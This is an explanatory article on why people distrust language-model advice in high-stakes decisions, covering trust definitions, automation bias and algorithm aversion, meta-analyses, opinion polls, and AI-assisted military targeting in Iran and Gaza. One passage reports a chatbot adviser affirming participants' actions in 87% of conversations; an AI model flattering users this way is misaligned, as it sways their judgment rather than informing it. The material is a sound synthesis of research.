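# Why people distrust large language models in high-stakes decisions

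## What is a trust gap, and when is distrust a mistake?

A large language model is an AI system that answers requests in ordinary language. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people find useful. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. The same model can draft a letter, summarise a court judgment or propose a diagnosis, and its prose is fluent whether or not the content is right.

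Professionals mostly use these models as decision support systems, which recommend or rank options while a person makes the decision. A doctor enters symptoms and gets a list of possible diseases, a lawyer asks for precedents, and a military staff officer asks for courses of action, or candidate plans for a mission. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) lists medical diagnosis, legal research, financial advice and educational assessment among the high-stakes fields where organisations now use language models. The advice can arrive before the person has formed a view. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a language model offered suggestions while doctors were still gathering information from a simulated patient.

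A decision is high-stakes when a mistake would do severe, irreversible harm, much of it to people other than the decision-maker. Diagnosis often meets all these conditions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable over half a million people a year in the United States. Harm on that scale is as much a reason to want good advice as to be wary of bad advice.

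People often hesitate to act on a language model's recommendations in high-stakes decisions. Journalists and researchers call this a "trust gap", but they use the phrase for several different things, some of which involve no mistake.

### Trust and reliance

The most widely used definition of trust comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They separated this willingness from the act of taking a risk. For example, a supervisor who thinks well of an employee takes no risk until she hands over an important account.

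In this model, people compare their trust with the risk they perceive, and they act only if the trust is greater. So a person can accept a chatbot's recipe but refuse its drug dose while holding the same opinion of the chatbot. Reluctance in high-stakes decisions is therefore weak evidence that people think badly of the adviser, since the higher risk alone may explain it.

Mayer and colleagues confined trust to parties that seem to act with a will of their own. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, they wrote, but does not trust the weather. Lee and See dropped that restriction in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that became the standard reference on trust in machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they could come to harm. Beliefs about the system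 shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to a behaviour, which is reliance. Other factors also affect whether trust leads to reliance, including workload, lack of time, the effort of using the system and the operator's confidence in their own skill.

One of these accounts defines trust as a willingness and the other as an attitude, but both distinguish it from behavior. For advice from a language model, the simplest definitions are that trust is a person's willingness to depend on the system when its mistakes could harm them or others, and reliance is what the person does with the advice, whether they follow it, ignore it or check it.

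How much people trust a system doesn't always match how much they rely on it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Someone else may think highly of a system but overrule it because they are sure of their own answer. The paper concludes that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI in the right cases.

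Questionnaires can also measure perceived trustworthiness, which differs from both trust and reliance. In *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues asked 752 British users to rate the language model they used most on eight qualities, including truthfulness, safety and privacy. Such ratings show how good people believe a model is, but not whether they are right or whether they would risk anything by relying on it.

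### Three meanings of "trust gap"

In experiments, "trust gap" usually refers to a source effect, in which people treat identical advice differently when told it comes from an AI rather than a human. If people follow the advice more often when it is labelled "human", there is a gap, but the experiment does not show which group is wrong. People may defer too much to human experts, while their scepticism towards the AI is about right. The label may also be informative, since a person who knows that AI systems have done badly on similar questions has a reason to discount the advice.

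In opinion polls, the trust gap is between how much people say they trust AI and how much they use it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 51% of American adults had used AI tools to research topics that interested them, but only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. The figures come from separate questions, so they don't by themselves prove that the same people both distrust AI and use it. Ipsos' *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway* gives more direct evidence, as two in three AI users said they didn't trust the tools but used them anyway. Among software developers, Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies "trust gap" in AI development tools* reported that 84% used AI tools or planned to. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reported from the same survey that 46% distrusted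 the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. All of these surveys asked about "AI" in general, but the AI tools used for research, writing and coding are largely language models.

All of this can be consistent. According to Mayer and colleagues, people need little trust when little is at risk. People can also use an answer without depending on it. In the Ipsos survey, only 29% of users said they skipped checking the AI's work because they trusted it.

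In the remaining sense, a trust gap is a difference between people's trust in a system and its measured reliability, and only this kind of gap shows an error. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task. Lee and See called trust that exceeds the system's reliability overtrust and trust that falls short of it distrust, so distrust in their sense is always a mistake. In ordinary usage, distrust can be correct, as when a person distrusts an unreliable system.

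*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), the best-known measurement of this gap for language models, compared how accurate people believed models' answers were with how accurate they actually were. People generally overestimated the accuracy, according to UC Irvine (2025), where the research took place, which suggests too much trust rather than too little. Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think they know a "calibration gap". He distinguishes it from a "discrimination gap", which concerns how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, a person could know that a model is right 90% of the time but be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

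### The four outcomes of advice

To find out whether people rely on advice in the right places, researchers look at single decisions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a widely used scheme by Schemmer and colleagues. The person answers first, then sees the AI's answer, then decides whether to change their own. Cases where the two agree reveal nothing about reliance, so only disagreements count. On a yes-or-no question, one side of every disagreement is right, which leaves four possibilities:

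| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | An error corrected | Automation bias |
| The person rejects it | Algorithm aversion | An error avoided |

Automation bias means following machine advice that is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine gave no warning. The table doesn't cover the second case, because there is no advice to follow or reject. In an example from Lee and See, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Wrong advice can also mislead experts. In a mammogram study that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when a simulated AI, not a language model, suggested the wrong category.

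Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is as good as or better than the alternative. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues made the pattern well known through experiments on people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a military example that long predates language models. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

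A single rejected answer is weak evidence of aversion, however. Kahn and colleagues, who used this coding in an experiment with West Point cadets, note that it cannot distinguish active distrust from confidence in one's first answer. Rejecting advice from a system that is usually worse than oneself is not aversion either, even when the system happens to be right. The table classifies outcomes, but calling someone averse or biased requires knowing how good the adviser is across many cases.

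### A hundred cases

Suppose a person faces 100 yes-or-no cases and would get 80 right alone. A model would get 90 right, and its errors are independent of the person's. Both are right in 72 cases (80% of 90) and both are wrong in 2 (20% of 10). They disagree in the other 26, of which the model gets 18 right and the person gets 8 right.

Everything now depends on what the person does in the 26 disagreements.

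| In the disagreements, the person | Right advice followed (of 18) | Wrong advice rejected (of 8) | Right answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ignores the model | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| follows it in a random half | 9 | 4 | 85 |
| always follows it | 18 | 0 | 90 |
| follows it only when it is right | 18 | 8 | 98 |

Here, a person who distrusts the model and ignores it gets ten fewer answers right than one who always follows it. Choosing at random between their own answer and the model's recovers only half of that loss on average. But a person who always follows the model gets eight cases wrong that they would have got right alone. Even someone who always chose the correct answer when either had it would get only 98 right, because both are wrong in the other two cases.

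Getting past 90 takes skill, because the person has to reject more wrong answers than right ones when 18 are right and only 8 are wrong. Someone who catches half of the wrong answers gains four cases, but rejecting four right ones cancels that gain. If nothing about a case indicates whether the model is wrong, the best policy is to accept its answer every time. Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because the person is merely complying. They are right that no judgment is involved, but in these conditions any attempt at judgment would lower the score. The eight wrong answers that the person accepts would all count as automation bias in the table of outcomes, even though no better policy was available.

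*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally makes the same distinction, between the loss caused by following advice too much or too little and the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. The two losses have different remedies. In the example, a person who follows the model's advice at random half the time can get five more answers right just by following it more often, but getting the next eight right requires some way of recognising the model's errors.

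People often fail both to follow right advice and to override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI model that was right in 75% of cases. They followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of trials with the plainest interface and in 66.9% with the richest. They would have reached 75% by following the advice every time. The richer interfaces led people to follow advice more often but didn't help them tell right advice from wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the same teams made both kinds of error while playing a question-answering game with AI teammates. They missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

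Quinnipiac University pollsters asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. In response, 81% wanted to rely on both, 14% on the human alone and 3% on the AI alone. A professor at the university took this as a sign of low trust. By the same arithmetic, though, wanting both is reasonable if the human can catch some of the tool's errors without overruling too many of its right answers. The 14% who preferred the human alone would be giving up accuracy.

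Whether distrust is a mistake also depends on the task, which cases the model gets wrong, and how much harm each error does. If the model gets only 70 right on another kind of case, a person who always follows it gets 10 fewer right than they would alone, so trust that fits one task can be a mistake on the next. If the model errs only in cases where the person errs too, the two disagree just 10 times and the model is right every time, so the person can't catch any of its errors. Always following the model leaves 10 errors and ignoring it leaves 20, so if the model's errors did on average more than twice as much damage as the person's, ignoring the model would do less harm even though it is more accurate. In a hospital or a war, that possibility is worth checking before calling the distrust irrational.

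This scheme fits language models imperfectly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the accept-or-reject design to studies of AI systems that output a single label, such as "malignant" or "benign". A language model may return a page of text with a correct diagnosis, a wrong dose and an invented reference, and a doctor can accept one part and reject another. The participants in these experiments are also rarely the people who make high-stakes decisions. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

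## How much do people distrust AI advice, and for which decisions?

Across two decades of experiments, people on average slightly preferred a human to an AI. That average is a poor guide to any one decision because people can strongly prefer either one. The main evidence comes from two 2025 meta-analyses of experiments that compared people's responses to an AI and to a human in the same role. Most of those experiments predate ChatGPT, so evidence about language models has to come from newer experiments and polls.

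### A small and uneven aversion

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that, on average, people responded less favourably to AI than to humans (d = −0.21). Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference would be about a third of a point. A randomly chosen person who had judged the human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen person who had judged the AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

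The results vary widely around this average. *Descriptive Statistics*, the analysis output behind the paper, estimates that 95% of new comparisons would fall between −1.20 and 0.78, a range from strong aversion to strong preference for the AI. Given this spread, about a third of comparisons should favour the AI.

Some of the variation follows the type of decision.

| Domain | Average effect (d) | Number of results |
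|---|---|---|
| Transportation | −0.80 | 7 |
| Legal and public safety | −0.45 | 28 |
| Social welfare | −0.40 | 15 |
| Investing and finance | −0.26 | 60 |
| Healthcare | −0.19 | 55 |
| Entertainment and lifestyle | −0.18 | 81 |
| Operations and management | −0.12 | 167 |

In *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from her business school, Esade, Valenzuela says responses are most negative in high-stakes domains. The table supports this for law and welfare, but healthcare scores about the same as entertainment, and the transportation figure rests on only seven results. The researchers also coded each task as high or low in consequences. Aversion was −0.28 for high-consequence tasks and −0.17 for the rest, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.11). Aversion may therefore grow with the stakes, but this evidence suggests only a small increase. The comparison is also between different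 experiments, not between high and low stakes on the same task.

The AI's autonomy made a clearer difference. Aversion was −0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and −0.05 when its autonomy was limited. People also preferred an expert to the AI (−0.27) but were indifferent between the AI and a non-expert (0.01). When a hospital or headquarters uses a decision support system, a person still makes the decision, which should reduce aversion, but the alternative to the system is usually a trained professional, which should increase it.

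Part of the average effect reflects a reasonable preference for the better adviser rather than algorithm aversion. The effect was −0.53 where the AI performed worse than the human. Where the AI performed better, it was −0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers did not record how the AI and the human compared for 275 of the 440 results, so we cannot tell from the overall figure how often people were wrong to prefer the human.

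Aversion also fell over time, from −0.42 in studies from 2015–2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the later period, people judged AI about as competent as humans (0.02), although their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) still favoured the human. Esade's article links the decline to the arrival of tools such as ChatGPT in 2022. The data can't establish that link, because the analysis covers articles only up to 2023 and groups everything since 2020 together.

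Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that aversion shrinks as experiments become more realistic, but the individual comparisons support this only weakly. Studies of actual behaviour found less aversion than studies of attitudes (−0.14 against −0.23), and studies with real incentives found less than those without (−0.16 against −0.22), but neither difference is statistically significant. Field studies found slightly more aversion than other studies. The effect was twice as large when the same people judged both the AI and the human (−0.38) as when each person judged only one (−0.19).

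### Capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to explain why people prefer AI in some studies and humans in others. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't require treating someone as an individual.

Researchers gathered 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies covered 93 kinds of decision, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Coders rated how capable people perceive AI to be at each kind of decision and how much the decision needs personal treatment. When AI was rated as more capable than humans and personal treatment as unnecessary, people preferred the AI (d = 0.27). In all other cases, they preferred the human (d = −0.50). If one response to an AI and one to a human were picked at random, the response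 to the AI would be more favourable about 58% of the time in the first group and 36% in the second.

People tend to favour AI for detecting fraud or sorting large datasets, and to resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of skin cancer, which AI has diagnosed as well as or better than people. Patients remain reluctant to rely on AI because they want someone to consider their own circumstances. If this explanation is right, making a model more accurate will not be enough to persuade people to use it for decisions that feel personal, including many high-stakes ones.

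The pattern survived several checks. In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the researchers removed eight outliers and, separately, dropped the lower-quality studies, and people still preferred AI only in the predicted group. Sorting tasks by how analytical or emotional they were did not identify where people prefer AI. Without the outliers, aversion was about as strong when one condition failed as when both did:

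| | Personal treatment unnecessary | Personal treatment necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI not seen as more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The ratings came from coders, so nobody measured what participants in the original experiments believed about the AI. The tasks also were not randomly assigned. A cancer diagnosis differs from a sales forecast in its stakes, in who answers for a mistake, and in how personal it is, and any of these differences could produce part of the effect.

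The two meta-analyses also disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people preferred AI more strongly when it was a physical robot, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people were more averse to robots than to any other type (−0.83). A finding about one subgroup can evidently depend on which experiments a team collects.

Neither team gives a separate estimate for language models. Qin and colleagues' list of articles ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and no title on it mentions a language model, so probably none of their experiments tested one. Zehnle and colleagues sorted AI into algorithms, systems, assistants and robots, with no category for language models, so they do not report how many of their experiments tested one. The number is unlikely to be large, because their articles end in 2023.

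### When people prefer the algorithm

The best-known evidence of a preference for machine advice comes from Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, who named it "algorithm appreciation" in 2019. Their participants made a numerical estimate, saw advice, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured how far they moved towards the advice. For example, someone who guesses 150, sees advice of 170 and settles on 160 has given the advice a weight of one half.

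People relied more on the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held for guessing someone's weight from a photograph, forecasting the popularity of songs and predicting romantic attraction. The tasks carried no serious consequences, and none of the advice came from a language model.

The preference for the algorithm's advice was weaker when people chose between its estimate and their own than when they chose between its estimate and another person's. Professional forecasters also gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and their answers were less accurate as a result. Both conditions are common in high-stakes work. A doctor or an intelligence analyst using a decision support system is usually an expert comparing the machine's answer with their own. Algorithm appreciation among the general public is therefore weak evidence that such experts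 will follow a model's advice.

### Experiments with language models

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a large preference for a language model as an adviser. In the experiment, the researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers told everyone truthfully which kind of adviser they had.

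Participants rated the model as more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92). This effect was more than four times the size of the average aversion in Zehnle and colleagues' data, and in the opposite direction. But the differences in participants' donations were not statistically significant. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. One likely reason is that the model and the humans gave similar advice, with averages of £36.70 and £35.90 when they suggested a sum.

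This comparison did not isolate the effect of the advice's source, because the conversations also differed. The model wrote 525 words on average and the human advisers 65. It also affirmed the participant's actions in 87% of conversations, against 47% for the humans, and people may simply like an adviser who writes more and agrees with them. The human advisers were also ordinary participants, and Zehnle and colleagues found no aversion to AI advice when the alternative was a non-expert. Only 64% of participants paired with a human believed their adviser was human, though the preference for the model held among those who did. By contrast, Maier and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Babin and Chauhan in which people preferred human advice to AI advice in economic games.

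A direct test of how stakes affect trust would give people the same language model's advice on the same task and vary only the consequences of an error. Maier and colleagues used a single prize and a question with no right answer, so their experiment cannot show what happens as the consequences of an error become more serious. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT, including their reactions to high-stakes scenarios. Men reported more trust than the other participants, but the group was too small to isolate the effect of the stakes.

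Some people say they act on AI advice in serious matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. But people do not seem to accept AI advice uncritically. *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

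Another experiment suggests that people don't always distrust AI more when the stakes are higher. *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, published by Brookings, reports a study in which 1,491 Americans read news excerpts about either AI or non-AI advances. People trusted the AI advances less, but the gap was smallest in medicine and largest in dating and relationships. Because the excerpts described technological progress rather than advice, the study is only indirect evidence of whether people would follow a model's recommendation.

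### Polls on trusting the answers

In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 about chatbots, which they defined for respondents with examples. The table shows, by topic, how many trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information at least "somewhat" and how many trusted it "very much".

| Topic | At least somewhat | Very much |
|---|---|---|
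| Public services | 71% | 24% |
| Climate change | 70% | 24% |
| Legal matters | 69% | 19% |
| Health | 67% | 18% |
| Elections | 63% | 16% |
| Personal relationships | 38% | 10% |

Trust does not fall steadily as the stakes rise. A bad answer about the law or a symptom can do great harm, yet people trust chatbots far more on both than on relationships. Qin and colleagues' account fits the low trust on relationships, where personal treatment matters, but it fits health less well. People may see medical information as general knowledge and a diagnosis as personal. They may also trust chatbots without preferring them, since respondents trusted experts, online search, and friends and family more on nearly every topic.

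American figures on health are much lower. Health Populi's *Consumers using AI for health* (2026) reported a poll of 1,343 adults by KFF, a health policy organisation, in February and March 2026. A third trusted AI to provide reliable information about physical health, and 23% about mental health. In an older KFF poll, people did trust AI less where a mistake would matter more. About one in three trusted chatbots on health, but more than half trusted AI on practical tasks such as cooking and home maintenance, according to PcMED Project's *US Poll Results*.

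The evidence on decisions about money is weak because Enock and Margetts did not ask about them. The nearest measure is Zehnle and colleagues' average of −0.26 for investing and finance, which shows moderate aversion to financial AI of all kinds rather than distrust of a chatbot's answers.

Polls about AI's effect on society don't measure whether people trust its advice. In a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, 40% thought AI would harm society and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Someone can hold both views and still think that a chatbot answers questions about tax law correctly. In the British survey, 70% worried about the risks of chatbots and about as many trusted their answers on health or law, so some respondents must have done both. Trusting AI to make decisions also differs from trusting its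 advice. An Economist/YouGov poll found that 72% of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions, but most people who ask a chatbot for information are not asking it to decide.

### Differences between countries

These polls differ too much to establish that the British trust chatbots about twice as much as Americans do. The British figure includes people who trusted chatbots "somewhat", while KFF counted those who trusted AI "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Enock and Margetts also recruited from an online panel whose members use technology more than most people. Of their respondents, 93% had used a language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 British survey by Ipsos.

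The meta-analyses compare countries more systematically but show no simple pattern. Qin and colleagues found that aversion was stronger in countries with high education and internet use, and that the preference for AI was stronger where unemployment was low. Lu, a co-author, suggests that people who fear losing their jobs to AI are less likely to welcome it. The data from Valenzuela's own meta-analysis show no reliable difference between regions, although she describes Western societies as generally more sceptical than Eastern ones. Aversion was about −0.16 in Europe, −0.24 in America and −0.27 in Asia, but these differences could easily be due to chance, and only 34 of the results came from Asia.

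### Why people use AI they say they distrust

Use has grown despite the distrust. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports, from Pew's data, that the share of American adults who have used chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that about a third of adults had asked AI for health information in the past year.

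Separating users from non-users resolves much of the apparent contradiction. KFF found that about eight in ten American adults who had not used AI for health distrusted its answers, while most of those who had used it trusted them (about two in three, according to Health Populi). If two thirds of the 29% of adults who used AI for physical health trust it, and a fifth of everyone else does, then about a third of all adults trust it, which matches the poll. On these figures, roughly 85% of the people who distrust AI's health answers are not using it for health. About one adult in ten uses it without trusting it, and separating the groups doesn't explain why.

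Use and trust are also linked in Britain, where Enock and Margetts found that the odds of trusting chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times as high among weekly users as among other people. Trust was far more strongly associated with weekly use than with age, education or politics. Experience may build trust, or people who distrust chatbots may never try them, and it is impossible to tell which from a single survey. Some people also use AI without trusting it, since most AI users in the Ipsos survey described earlier said they distrusted the tools.

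People use chatbots they distrust partly because many of the tasks are low-stakes. Among regular British users, 64% used chatbots very often for practical tasks such as writing and factual searches, while 31% used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support. But many uses are consequential. In the survey behind Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026), 44% of the people asked had used chatbots for information about treatments and 29% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Wrong advice about whether to see a doctor could delay urgent care.

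People may also check a chatbot's answers afterwards. Some of Gaba and colleagues' interviewees could judge ChatGPT's answers when they knew the subject, and others looked elsewhere for confirmation. Pew also found that 42% had used a chatbot to learn more about a diagnosis they already had from a doctor or other professional, so the chatbot was adding to expert advice instead of replacing it. Checking protects someone who uses a chatbot before a doctor's appointment, unless they skip the appointment on the chatbot's advice.

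Convenience is the best-supported explanation for why people use AI for health advice. In a Pew Research Center survey, 55% cited speed, the most common reason, and 43% wanted health information at little or no cost. An earlier Pew report found that people who use chatbots for health are more likely to call them convenient than accurate. For some people, the alternative is no advice at all. In KFF's poll, one in five of those who used AI for health named cost or difficulty getting care as a major reason. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough over a better one that is harder to reach. That choice can be sensible for someone who cannot see a doctor, even if they would rightly prefer one.

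Poll wording accounts for some of the remaining variation in poll results. When Pew asked in October 2025 how often people got health information from chatbots, 7% said often or extremely often and 59% said never, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*. These answers could be reported as 7% relying on chatbots for health or as about 41% using them. Trust also depends on what people have in mind. *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (Scribner, 2026) reports a Morning Consult poll in which trust in AI rose from 41% to 55% after respondents read positive examples, including fraud detection and a tool that finds pancreatic cancer on scans. Most of the leading examples were specialised systems, not chatbots, so people who say whether they trust "AI" may not be thinking of a language model.

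## How do soldiers and officers respond to advice from AI?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A software platform called the Maven Smart System helped select them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts that pace at ten times what was possible before Maven. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days.

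Maven included a language model, so the American military relied on one in wartime, at least as part of a larger system. That does not show whether the people using it trusted it, because soldiers use the tools their commanders give them. The best evidence on trust comes from experiments with Israeli personnel, West Point cadets and senior American officers, though none of these tested a language model.

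### The language model in the Iran campaign

The data company Palantir builds Maven, which combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence. According to The Decoder's summary of reports by the Washington Post and the Guardian, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons, taking account of stockpiles and past performance against similar targets, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Anthropic's Claude is one of Maven's components.

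Claude's share of this work is not public. Defense One (2026) objected to accounts of a "Claude-based system" at the centre of operational decisions, because the model is only one part of Maven. The platform also uses computer vision to find objects in images, which does not require a language model. A week into the war, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude. Claude may have proposed targets, or mostly searched and summarised documents. People could reasonably trust it with one of these jobs and not the other.

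Whatever Claude's share, the military had come to depend heavily on the Maven platform. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. A staff that small cannot do the same work by hand, so it has to rely on the software even if it has doubts. The Pentagon was cutting ties with Anthropic when the war began. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a reprint of the Washington Post's report, says the tool could be difficult to give up.

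Critics of the Iran campaign mostly worry that people trust AI too much. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Former officials said the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, but the humans may have been unable to keep up (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). One of them, Steven Feldstein, thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. Questions about the AI had grown after a missile killed more than 170 people at a school in Minab.

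These criticisms are about how an institution used a system. To find out whether individuals trust AI advice too much or too little, researchers have to control the advice and observe how people respond to it.

### Israeli personnel approving strikes

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They built a replica that copied the interface and functions of a decision support system a military had used for targeting. Participants considered simulated strikes using intelligence from either the system or human analysts. Before the study, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* described two plausible outcomes. People might defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of the AI's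 limitations and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for its mistakes.

Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. He does not say how large the difference was.

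Most research on AI advice lacks a direct test of stakes, but this comes close because the task stayed the same while the expected harm varied. The result supports the idea that people become warier of AI as the consequences get worse. But the gap could also widen without officers thinking any less of the AI. Suppose an officer believes that 90% of a human analyst's targets are genuine, compared with 80% of the system's, and values destroying a genuine target at 10. A strike then has an expected value of 9 if the analyst recommends it and 8 if the system does. The officer would approve both strikes if the expected civilian harm counted as 2, but only the one the analyst recommended if it counted as 8.5.

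The officer's opinion of the two sources stays the same throughout this example. The small difference between them matters only when the decision is close. Real commanders cannot put lives and military value on a single scale this neatly, but the law of war requires a similar comparison because it prohibits civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

The gap reflects the source of the advice, so it does not show which group decided better. Shereshevsky also reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but by his account they compared the AI with human intelligence. The finding therefore means that participants did not defer to the AI more than to a person, and they could still have deferred too much to both. If they approved 90% of strikes recommended by a human and 80% of those recommended by the system, they would count as averse to AI but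 would still approve most of its recommendations, including most of its mistakes unless they could recognise them.

More detailed information closed the gap. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. A commenter there who read the paper says the second experiment added three points of source data to the strike scenarios. Participants may have doubted the system because they could not see what its recommendation was based on. Or, once they had the evidence, they may have judged it directly and cared less about who had collected it.

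When soldiers stop treating an AI's recommendations differently from a human's, they may have become better at judging them or easier to persuade. It is impossible to tell which from approval rates alone. The difference matters because language models can write a detailed justification for any target. If detail is enough to win approval, soldiers may accept a model's bad recommendations along with its good ones.

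The source of the intelligence was only one influence on the decisions. The same reader lists several personal characteristics associated with approving more strikes, including vengefulness towards the adversary, conservative politics and being male.

### The dispute over Lavender

The Israeli results seem to conflict with the best-known reports about military AI. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* published an investigation of Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected militants, though it was not a language model. According to a summary of the reports in *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by a reader at Schneier on Security, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war, and many operators trusted it so much that they approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Ben Daniel's 2026 opinion essay in the same magazine, *Israel's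 leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, still describes a process in which people could approve targets in seconds.

The Israeli military contested the reports. It described the "system" as a database that analysts used to verify targets, according to a statement published in Today in the Markets. It also said its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for every target. RUSI, a British defence think tank, states that military lawyers must approve every target, even when there are hundreds in a day. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, only a commander can make the final decision to use force.

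Most of this does not answer the claim that operators had only seconds to decide. A lawyer can sign off a target in 20 seconds, and a rule that requires an assessment does not show how long anyone spent on it. Citing a Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues call the claim "likely incorrect", and they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

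The number of targets makes short reviews plausible but doesn't prove that they happened. If one person spent 20 seconds on each of 37,000 targets, the work would take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take almost 6,200 hours. According to Ben Daniel, the Israeli army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. A large staff could still have examined each one carefully, so judging the reviews would require knowing how many reviewers there were and what they did.

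Even if the 20-second figure is right, it is weak evidence that operators trusted Lavender. An operator might approve a target quickly because a commander has already decided that the system's output is good enough. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about standard procedures. If an army instructs its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote the instruction, and the personnel who follow it may have no automation bias themselves.

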